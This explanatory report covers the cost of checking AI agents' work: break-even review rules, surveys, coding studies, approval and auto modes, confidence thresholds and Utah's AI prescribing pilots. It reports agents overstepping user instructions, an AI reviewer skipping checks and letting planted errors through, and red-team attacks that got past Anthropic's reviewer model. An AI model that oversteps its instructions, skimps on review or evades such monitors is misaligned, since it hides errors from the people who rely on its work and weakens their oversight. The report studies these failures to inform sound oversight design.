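Checking isn't worthwhile when an agent's error rate is below q†. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600 minutes, then q† is 0.85%. A draft is worth checking for about 12 minutes if the agent errs 10% of the time, and for less than a minute if it errs 1% of the time.

A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85%, for any agent worse than q†. Improving the agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until the agent is good enough to go unchecked.

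The formula also gives the time lost by misjudging an agent's reliability. With the same numbers, a reviewer who believes a fairly unreliable agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task before delivery but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time later lost to errors is included. A reviewer who underestimates the agent's reliability tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs by looking up lines in company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure that Lijo had planted. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of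 checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. The reviewer nearly always checked either every line or none, which doesn't match the gradual change the formula predicts.

### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for the break-even rule. It tested models on reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and other work that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had supplied. For a subset of 220 tasks, the professionals estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked those estimates. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, which made it 90 times faster.

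Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a result, and they preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if a professional reviewed GPT-5's draft and redid the whole task whenever the draft wasn't the better one. The model runs for 4.5 minutes and the professional needs 404 minutes to do the task, so the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. This is the same calculation as in the break-even rule, with the model's running time in place of the time for instructions. A model breaks even here if experts prefer its work about 28% of the time, and one of the four OpenAI models fell below that.

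| Model | Share preferred | Speed before review | One draft, then redo | New drafts until one is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The 1.12 estimate is probably too low in one respect, because a draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid just that share of the losing drafts, the work would go about 2.2 times faster. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to write the instructions, which were unusually complete, and it assumes that the review catches every error. It also leaves out the damage from disasters, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic".

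These models are now outdated, and a current one would win more often. But Lijo calculated that even if every draft were acceptable, the work would go at most 3.6 times faster, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Review would then take up almost all of the time. The 109 minutes are only a rough proxy for a manager's review time, since the graders were comparing several pieces of work on somebody else's task. A manager who set the task might need much less.

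### What people report about checking

The highest published figures for time spent checking AI come from finance departments. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 48% of finance professionals spend 15 or more hours a week checking AI, and 19% spend more than 30. The market research company IDC ran the survey, and Sage, which sells accounting software, paid for it. Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), reports an average of nearly 13 hours a week among the 2,275 senior finance staff IDC surveyed in February 2026, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees.

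In an IDC brief from April, *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, Permenter and Bindels (2026) explain that they averaged the midpoints of the time bands respondents chose, which came to about 12.9 hours. They warn that some respondents may have counted their own hours and others their whole team's. The press release omits this warning. The question covered "automated systems" as well as AI, so some of the hours may be checks that finance departments made long before they had agents. The share of respondents from North America also differs, at 63% in the press release and 46% in the brief.

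Permenter and Bindels also estimate that working out how the AI reached its results takes about 26% of the time the AI saves. They give no figure for the hours saved, so the survey can't show whether checking takes more time than the AI saves. The survey is better evidence that finance staff find checking a burden than of how many hours each spends on it.

Accounting Today set this survey beside three others, all from companies that sell business software:

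| Survey | Time saved | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min a week | 4 h 20 min checking |
| Foxit, other users | 3 h 36 min a week | 3 h 50 min checking |
| Workday | 1 to 7 hours a week for 85% of employees | 37% of the time saved, on correcting and rewriting |
| insightsoftware | 1 to 5 hours a week for most | Extra work "frequently" for 20%, "sometimes" for 63% |

Subtracting checking time removes almost all of the gain in Foxit's survey but leaves nearly two thirds of it in Workday's. Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. People who say AI saves them four hours may have already subtracted the time they spend checking, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Workday's survey covered more than 3,000 employees, and only 14% of them said they consistently get clear, positive outcomes from AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

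Surveys of this kind also miss the extra work that AI users create for other people, because the sender can truthfully report having saved time. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp and Stanford polled 1,150 US employees, and 40% said they had received AI-generated work in the previous month that looked finished but lacked substance.

### What studies of programmers measured

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

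The 19% figure describes a typical task, but when Lijo reanalysed METR's data by total hours, the figure was 24%. Because there were so few developers, a more cautious method gives an interval for the 19% that just includes zero. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine returning developers using newer tools were about 18% faster with AI, though METR warned that the choice of tasks and people may have distorted the result.

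Larger studies, several of them brought together in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), suggest that the delay moves from writing code to the stages after it. In one of them, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autonomous agents raised the number of saved changes by 180% but the number of released versions by only 30%. Review and testing could account for much of the gap, although some changes may have been too trivial to release, or users may not have wanted new versions any faster.

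At Google, the author of a change spends about an hour of active work on it between sending it for review and submitting it. That figure isn't specific to AI-written code, but if it stayed the same while a team went from 10 changes a week to 28, the authors alone would need about 28 hours a week for this stage instead of 10. Bhati reports that in a Stanford collection of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the users' saved changes, and somebody had to read enough of the rest to reject it.

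### How checking grows with the job

As agents take on longer tasks, the amount of human work per task matters more. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as E separate decisions. A share ν of them are novel, which means that the agent can't predict what the person wants and has to receive instructions. Human effort W is then

$$W = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E,$$

where the other three terms are the average effort per decision for checking the work, correcting it and dividing the job into pieces. A job twice as large needs twice the effort. A better agent makes the numbers in the brackets smaller, but the effort still grows in proportion to the job.

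The effort of doing a job by hand also grows in proportion to its size, so the model predicts that if delegation saves half the time on a small job, it will save half on a large one.

The savings depend on novelty and on how far a program can check the result. Liang combines the two in a formula, and putting in some sample values gives the human effort per 100 decisions, where instructing the agent on one novel decision counts as 1:

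| | A program can check it | Only a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of decisions are novel | 4 (routine bug fixes) | 17 (standard reports) |
| 80% of decisions are novel | 18 (a new algorithm with tests) | 87 (product strategy) |

Liang chose the formula's coefficients rather than measuring them. In the paper's simulations, effort also grows in proportion to the size of the task, but the program almost guarantees this result by adding the same average effort for every decision. The model is useful for showing what an employer could change. Automatic tests move a job to the left of the table, and teaching moves it up. An ordinary expense claim involves many novel decisions for an agent that has never seen the company's rules, and a good skill makes most of them routine.

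The assumptions behind proportional growth may also fail. One instruction can settle many decisions, as when a manager tells an agent to use last year's format throughout. An agent might also learn during the task. If learning reduced the chance that the t-th decision is novel to 1/t, 100 decisions would need 5.2 instructions on average and 200 would need 5.9. In March 2026, Liang knew of no system that learned this way, and considered such learning the most likely reason the model would turn out wrong.

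How often a person needs to check also depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose the agent must have at least an 80% chance of getting from one check to the next without a mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, the person has to check every 22 steps, and if each is 99.9% reliable, every 223. Employers may respond by giving the agent jobs ten times as long. The number of checks per job would then stay the same, but each would cover ten times as much work.

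### Why a firm may skip the check

In February 2026, three economists turned the cost of checking into a theory of the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of having an agent do it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of having a person verify the result is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

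where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience and t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. That can be a fraction of a second for code that won't run and years for an investment. Nobody spends those years staring at the investment, but in the model the checker remains responsible for it throughout, and the firm pays for that responsibility.

An agent takes over a task when it costs less than a person's wage. Checking is affordable when it costs less than the firm's budget for it. This gives four zones:

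| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is cheaper | Safe industrial zone: agents work and people check | Runaway risk zone: agents work unchecked |
| A person is cheaper | Human artisan zone: people work and others can check them | Pure tacit zone: people work and nobody can readily check them |

A firm may profit from operating in the runaway risk zone because it doesn't bear the whole cost of a mistake. Suppose checking a batch of invoices costs $50 and prevents errors that would cost $200 on average. A firm that had to pay the full $200 would check. If customers bear $170 of it, the firm loses only $30 to errors, so it saves $20 by not checking. Competition makes this worse by favouring the cheaper product, since buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which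 would move the cost of errors back to the firm.

This part of the argument is ordinary economics and doesn't depend on AI. The paper has no data on how much work falls into the risky zone.

### Future checkers and the experts who teach agents

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will make checkers scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are giving agents the routine work on which juniors used to learn. In the model, experience grows with hands-on work T_m and simulated practice T_sim, and fades at a rate δ, so in the long run it settles at

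$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{\delta}.$$

If agents take over half of the hands-on work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half, and the cost of each check doubles. Firms could pay juniors to practise on simulated cases instead. But the paper concedes that an agent could do any task that people can simulate perfectly.

The evidence supports parts of this chain. The paper cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. It also cites research on robotic surgery, where trainees got less practice and had to pick up skills unofficially. The advanced programmers in the coding experiment fixed far more silent defects than the beginners, so experience seems to help. None of these studies shows a shortage of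 competent checkers, which would take years to appear.

The doubling also depends on wages staying the same. Elsewhere in the paper, wages rise faster than experience, and the same formula then makes less experienced checkers cheaper per check.

A related claim is that experts train their replacements. Every correction an expert writes records how to handle a hard case, and the company can use it to improve the agent. An expert who refuses to write them gains little, because a competitor will accept the fee. Catalini and colleagues leave this effect out of their core equations and treat it as an extension. The simulated bank agent provides some evidence for the claim, since corrections helped it, but it still failed most of its tasks and could not have replaced its teachers.

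### Does checking have to take human time?

The theory's main conclusion, that human checking limits what agents can add to the economy, is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only if people still have to do it. Once a program can make the check, as when it runs a test on some code, they count it as execution. Verification therefore always takes human time, whether the total amount of it grows or shrinks.

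The economists do consider using AI to check AI, and allow for its cost to fall towards zero. They argue that it creates false confidence, because an agent and a checker with similar training will overlook the same things. To account for this, their model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people want by a "correlation penalty", which they assume is much larger than one but don't estimate.

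AI checkers have a mixed record, but a better one than this suggests. Microsoft's Universal Verifier missed a much smaller share of failures than the people in Microsoft's third study, though on different tasks. In Lijo's experiment, Claude models produced both the drafts and the review, and the reviewer still corrected all 20 of the wrong figures whose lines it looked up. It could compare those figures with the company filings, which matters more than whether two models are similar. But Lijo had planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch mistakes that Claude models tend to make.

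Checking by AI can fail the break-even test too. In another part of the experiment, a cheap model wrote 20 briefs and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The reviewer found nothing to correct, and neither arrangement let an error through.

When a program can check whether the work is right, people spend their time writing the test, and each later check takes almost no time. Like the two hours of teaching in the first example, the time spent on the test is spread over more tasks with every repetition. Someone in the finance department still has to explain that client dinners belong under the project, but a program can then apply that rule to the next thousand claims. A program can't check whether an investment was a good idea when nobody will know for ten years.

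## Deciding how much of an agent's work to check

An employer has several options between checking all of an agent's work and checking none of it. They differ in how much a person looks at and in what the agent can do before anyone looks.

| Level of checking | Remaining risk | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The person approves a bad action out of habit | Rejecting the action prevents it |
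| Approve only consequential actions | The software doesn't recognise an action as consequential, or harmless steps add up to a wrong result | Usually possible, because actions that skip approval should be reversible |
| Review every result | The reviewer misses an error | Easy if the agent stops at a draft, harder once it has sent or submitted the work |
| Review selected results | The reviewer also never sees errors in the rest | As above for selected work, but the rest goes straight out |
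| Sample after the fact | Most errors fall outside the sample | Possible for a ledger entry, but not for an email |

### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch a harmful one, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers' own code wasn't at risk, so people protecting their own files might reject dangerous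 commands more often.

Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than errors, but people seem to pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones.

Many users turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off completely.

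In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share rises to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approve each step.

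This doesn't show that experienced users are more watchful. Someone who approves every action can refuse the next one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic suggests in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, that some users may have turned approvals off because they disliked the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The published figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake. Interrupting also requires someone to watch, which gets harder as the agent works for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

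### Approving only consequential actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its individual and Team plans. It lets harmless actions through and has a second AI model review the others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts them:

1. Reading and searching files needs no approval, because it changes nothing.
2. Editing files inside the project needs none either, because users can review the changes and restore earlier versions.
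3. Everything else, including running commands and sending data elsewhere, goes to the reviewer model. It blocks actions that are destructive, expose data or affect other people. A clear request from the user can lift many of these blocks, but not the one on sending code or secrets to outsiders. For that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When the reviewer model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over.

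In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

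Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Auto mode, like the approvals in Magentic-UI, checks only for dangerous actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent from filing a client dinner under travel. Somebody still has to check whether the work is right. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, for instance, run auto mode and then review the finished code.

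### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing every result can catch ordinary errors that approvals miss, but people in experiments overlooked many of them, and the review can take more time than the agent saves. Reviewers also see the result only after the agent has acted. The employer can limit the damage by having the agent stop at a draft, such as an expense claim that it fills in but does not submit, because rejecting a draft wastes only time.

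To save time, a reviewer can check only the doubtful items. If the agent states its confidence in each item, the reviewer sets a threshold c, checks everything below it and accepts the rest. For N items, the share to review, B, and the share of errors that slip through, E, are

$$B(c) = \frac{\text{items with confidence below } c}{N}, \qquad E(c) = \frac{\text{wrong items with confidence } c \text{ or higher}}{N}.$$

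The reviewer wants the lowest threshold that keeps E within an acceptable limit. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 figures, 50 of them are wrong and the limit is 1%, or 10 errors. If 400 figures have a confidence below 0.9 and these include 42 of the errors, a threshold of 0.9 means checking 40% of the work and letting eight errors through. But that assumes the reviewer corrects every error among the 400. If the reviewer caught only half of them, 29 errors would remain, almost three times the limit.

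### How much review a confidence rating saves

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured what share of an agent's work to review on six kinds of document task from financial firms, including extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether a closing balance agrees with a list of transactions. Four AI models did the tasks using three tool designs. The first only did the task. The second also cited its sources, stated its confidence in each item and declined to answer when the document didn't support an answer. The third did everything the second did, then checked its own output against the source.

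Ahuja set the limit at errors in 1% of items. The results for each design cover 20 configurations.

| Tool | Share to review in practice | Share to review with hindsight | Stayed within the limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 48.8% | 40.0% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Self-verification added | 43.5% | 47.0% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

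The plain tool gives reviewers no way to choose what to check, so they have to check everything. Stating confidence and citing sources cut the share to be checked to 49%. Self-verification cut it to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool. The tools without self-verification exceeded the error limit in three of 20 configurations, compared with four for self-verification, so Ahuja overstates the difference by describing self-verification as the only design that broke the limit.

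The saving is modest because the models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to which items were wrong. Ahuja measured the chance that a correct item had a higher rating than a wrong one, which would be 50% if the ratings were useless. The tools averaged 63% without self-verification and 65% with it, but only 52% on summaries of real company filings.

The type of task may be a better guide to what needs checking. The models got every item right when extracting fund terms but only 80% when reconciling balances. A firm could review all the reconciliations and only a sample of the extractions. It would first have to test whether this difference holds on its own documents, because Ahuja generated most of the test documents with a program, which made them cleaner than real ones.

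One successful run is not enough to justify checking an agent's work less. In Ahuja's test, 57 of the 72 combinations of task, model and tool got every item right in at least one run. Only 32 also passed stricter tests, which required accuracy over all cases, consistency between runs, real citations and useful confidence ratings.

### Why hindsight understates the work

Anyone who already knows which items are wrong can set the threshold just above the highest-rated error. Suppose that error is rated 0.85 in January. A threshold of 0.86 would have caught every January error with the least reviewing. But in February the agent makes an error rated 0.93, which the January threshold would not catch. Nobody could have known at the start of February that the threshold needed to be 0.94, so an employer has to leave a margin, which means reviewing more items.

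To imitate real use, Ahuja set the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The share of cases to review rose from 40% to 49% for tools with citations and confidence, and from 37.5% to 100% for the plain tool. The plain tool's share rose because the 37.5% was calculated in hindsight, using knowledge of the errors that no reviewer would have.

With self-verification, the hindsight figure is higher. A threshold chosen in hindsight always meets the limit, but the practical thresholds were too low in four of the 20 configurations, so some of the apparent saving probably came from letting too many errors through.

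### Sampling after the fact

Checking a random sample of finished work costs least, but it mainly measures how often the agent errs. It stops few individual errors, and by the time a person finds one, the agent may have paid the wrong supplier. If a company checks a random 10% of its expense claims and k of the claims are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the wrong ones is roughly

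$$1 - 0.9^k.$$

With five wrong claims, the chance is 41%. It takes 22 to raise it to 90%.

Small samples also make it hard to measure how well reviewers detect defects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 20 defects in 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two defects, so missing one cuts the reviewer's measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. A company can measure this better by including more defective items in the sample and adjusting the calculation for this. It still needs some random checks to find errors that nobody suspects.

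### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah moves through three levels of checking as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer health questions. The one-year pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

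In a Utah pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. Physicians then review the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 further patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to roughly 600.

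In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, but from the second stage on, a patient may already be using the medication when a physician finds the mistake. The state limits this risk by allowing the AI to prescribe only from an approved list of acne medications applied to the skin. A patient can stop using a cream, although that won't reverse a reaction that has already happened. The state generally demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

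In such pilots, the AI typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, as well as the required number of patients, before the company can move on. Nolla reports to the state every month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI. This gives the company a financial reason to keep checking, much as Catalini and colleagues recommend for agents in general.

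An older Utah pilot shows why agreement rates need careful reading. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, although the state has started an independent review.

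High agreement can also arise without much judgement. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders pass or fail 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail five, and they disagree on ten, so they agree on 90%. But each passes 90% of the items, so they would agree on 82% even if they passed items at random (0.9² + 0.1²). A common measure called kappa gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

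$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time and catch nothing.

### What a clean record would prove

Suppose physicians checked n prescriptions in a pilot like Nolla's and found no errors. This is a hypothetical record and not a result from Utah. If the AI's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

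$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean cases, meaning cases with no confirmed errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500, it is about 0.6%, which could still mean up to 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. A single confirmed error among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.95%. It would take about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

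Even these figures hold only if the physicians catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so it doubles if they miss half of the errors. No study in Utah has measured that share, and physicians looking at acne may do better than people checking unfamiliar work. But any reviewer would miss some mistakes at first, because it takes time to see whether a treatment works. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may reveal some of these.

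| What the clean record covers | Upper bound after 100 cases | Upper bound after 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, with every error caught | 3% | 0.6% |
| All cases, with half of the errors caught | 6% | 1.2% |
| A type of case that makes up a tenth of the total | 26% | 6% |

The last row matters when the work changes. An AI could do well overall but badly on an uncommon kind of patient. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes one day to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and a clean record with adults would prove little about teenagers. Errors can also cluster, so if the AI misreads photos taken in poor light, checking 500 well-lit photos won't reveal the problem.

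Utah has already tightened one pilot for a similar reason. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before its AI could renew any without a physician's prior approval. The state changed this to 250 for each group of medications, so success with one group no longer counts towards another. After the first 250 renewals in a group, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Jarmak similarly recommends giving coding agents authority over one class of action at a time.

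A model update weakens the record further, because the old cases tested a different model. The company can rerun those cases to check whether the new model fails on any that the old one got right. Nolla says it tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the AI made no errors in a test of that size, the bound would fall to 0.03%, but only for cases like those tested.

Weekly samples may be slow to reveal that an update has made a model less accurate. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week. If the new model is wrong 5% of the time, the first sample has a 64% chance of containing an error. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 18%, and the physicians would need about 15 weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

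### A second AI as reviewer

Having another AI check the agent's work saves human time, and a model doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its success rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, tested the reviewer model with attacks designed to get past it. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

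The main objection, which Catalini and colleagues raise, is that two models may have the same blind spots. If the agent makes an error in a share e of its tasks and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, then

$$\text{undetected errors} = e \times m.$$

If an agent errs 10% of the time and the model reviewing its work misses 10% of those errors, the rate of undetected errors is 1%. But the miss rate has to be measured on this agent's own mistakes. If both models misunderstand the same expense rule, the reviewer might miss half of the errors, which would raise the undetected rate to 5%.

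Anthropic's test allows a rough look at overlapping blind spots, though between people and an AI:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were evidently harder for both to recognise. Stopping every command that either one caught would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Two models with similar training might overlap even more in what they miss, but Anthropic didn't measure that.

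Asking a model to check its own work seems to do little to improve accuracy. In Ahuja's experiment, the self-verifying tools were more accurate than the plain ones in four configurations and less accurate in 11. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that self-verification helps.

A reviewer that works from different information is more promising. Anthropic gives its reviewer model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the results of those actions, so a plausible excuse from the agent can't affect its verdict. But the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. For an expense claim, a reviewer model could receive the receipt and the company's rules but not the agent's reasons for choosing a budget.

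Agreement between models can hide a shared mistake. In Ahuja's study, the answer key was wrong in a case about classifying a client under financial regulations. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, while a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating results that looked implausible.

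A company that uses a second AI therefore needs people to review a random sample of the cases where the two models agree, as well as the cases where they disagree. If people carefully checked 300 of the agreed cases and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of shared mistakes would be about 1%. That may be too high where a single mistake could do serious damage, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

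## What slows and speeds adoption in workplaces

Employers have a lot of work to do before an agent can start. To have an agent handle expense claims, for example, an employer has to find the person who knows the procedure, who may be a clerk rather than the head of finance. The employer then has to record the procedure or write it down, remove private data from the record, give the agent access to the expenses portal, test the agent, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Somebody also has to update the instructions whenever the portal or the expense policy changes.

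The evidence on these steps is uneven:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Find someone who knows the procedure | Practitioners' reports and business-school case studies |
| Record it or write it down | Controlled tests, mostly on simulated tasks |
| Remove private data | Warnings from the companies that sell recorders |
| Grant access | Accounts of incidents |
| Test the agent | Experiments on how well people and models check work |
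| Assign responsibility | One randomised experiment with managers |
| Update the instructions | Practitioners' reports |

### Setup and upkeep

Recording a demonstration takes an expert little time, about a minute and a half on average in *Work2Skill*. Judging the agent's work takes far longer, according to MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, which draws on the work of two professors who study how large firms introduce agents. It advises employers to reward experts for this checking. Otherwise the checking is extra work on top of their normal job, and experts who expect the agent to replace them have even less reason to help.

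The upkeep of skills is easy to underestimate. A company with 100 skills that each need two 45-minute updates a year spends 150 hours a year updating them. When a portal is redesigned, the agent usually fails visibly and somebody notices. But a policy change may not alter the screen, so if the finance team lowers the hotel limit and nobody edits the skill, the agent will keep applying the old limit without any error message.

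Max Gladysh, co-founder of the AI consulting firm BotsCrew, says that most of the effort comes at the start, and that people later need to supervise only the exceptions, though some supervision is always needed. Companies get into trouble when they "budget AI like a software install", Gladysh says in Founder Reports' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* (2026). This is the experience of one consultant, who sells this kind of help.

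Employers who skip the setup may leave that work to their staff. The software company Glean found that workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. About 2.3 of those hours go on giving it missing context, according to The AI Daily Brief. The survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, Eberly reports in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*. Glean sells software that gives AI access to company information, so it has an interest in this finding. If 50 people in a company explain the same expense rules to an AI every week, one well-maintained skill could replace most of those explanations.

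### What a recording picks up

A recorder captures whatever is on the screen, including things the task doesn't need. Someone demonstrating how to file an expense claim may also record a colleague's salary in an open spreadsheet, a customer's message in a pop-up or the card number on a receipt. A keystroke log can contain a password that the screen shows only as dots.

The finished skill may contain none of the recorded details, because a well-written one replaces names and dates with blanks. But the video and the log remain until somebody deletes them. One precaution is to record an invented claim in a test account, but invented claims tend to be tidy, and the agent most needs to see untidy ones.

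The customers and colleagues who appear in a recording usually haven't agreed to it. European data protection law allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and regulators there doubt that employees can freely consent to recording by their employer, since they might face consequences for refusing. These problems are larger for software that observes ordinary work all day than for a recording that an employee starts and stops.

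Privacy objections have already delayed one product that records users' screens. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable. Security researchers found that an early version stored the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database. Microsoft postponed the launch, added encryption, made the feature optional and released it widely only in April 2025. Recall was not a teaching tool, and there are no good figures on how often privacy concerns stop workplaces from recording demonstrations.

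### The comparison with a new hire

Founder Reports, a business publication, surveyed 2,052 employed adults in the United States in October 2026, all of whom used AI for work at least once a week. It asked the 1,856 who had ever trained an employee to compare the effort of "training, overseeing, checking, and fixing AI's work" with the effort of bringing a new employee up to speed. Of these people, 60% found the AI work at least as demanding. A third found it more demanding, and 40% found it less demanding.

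The comparison counts four activities on the AI side but only one on the human side, although new hires also make mistakes that somebody has to find and fix. The survey also covers AI tools in general, so some respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot. It leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, who might have rated the effort higher.

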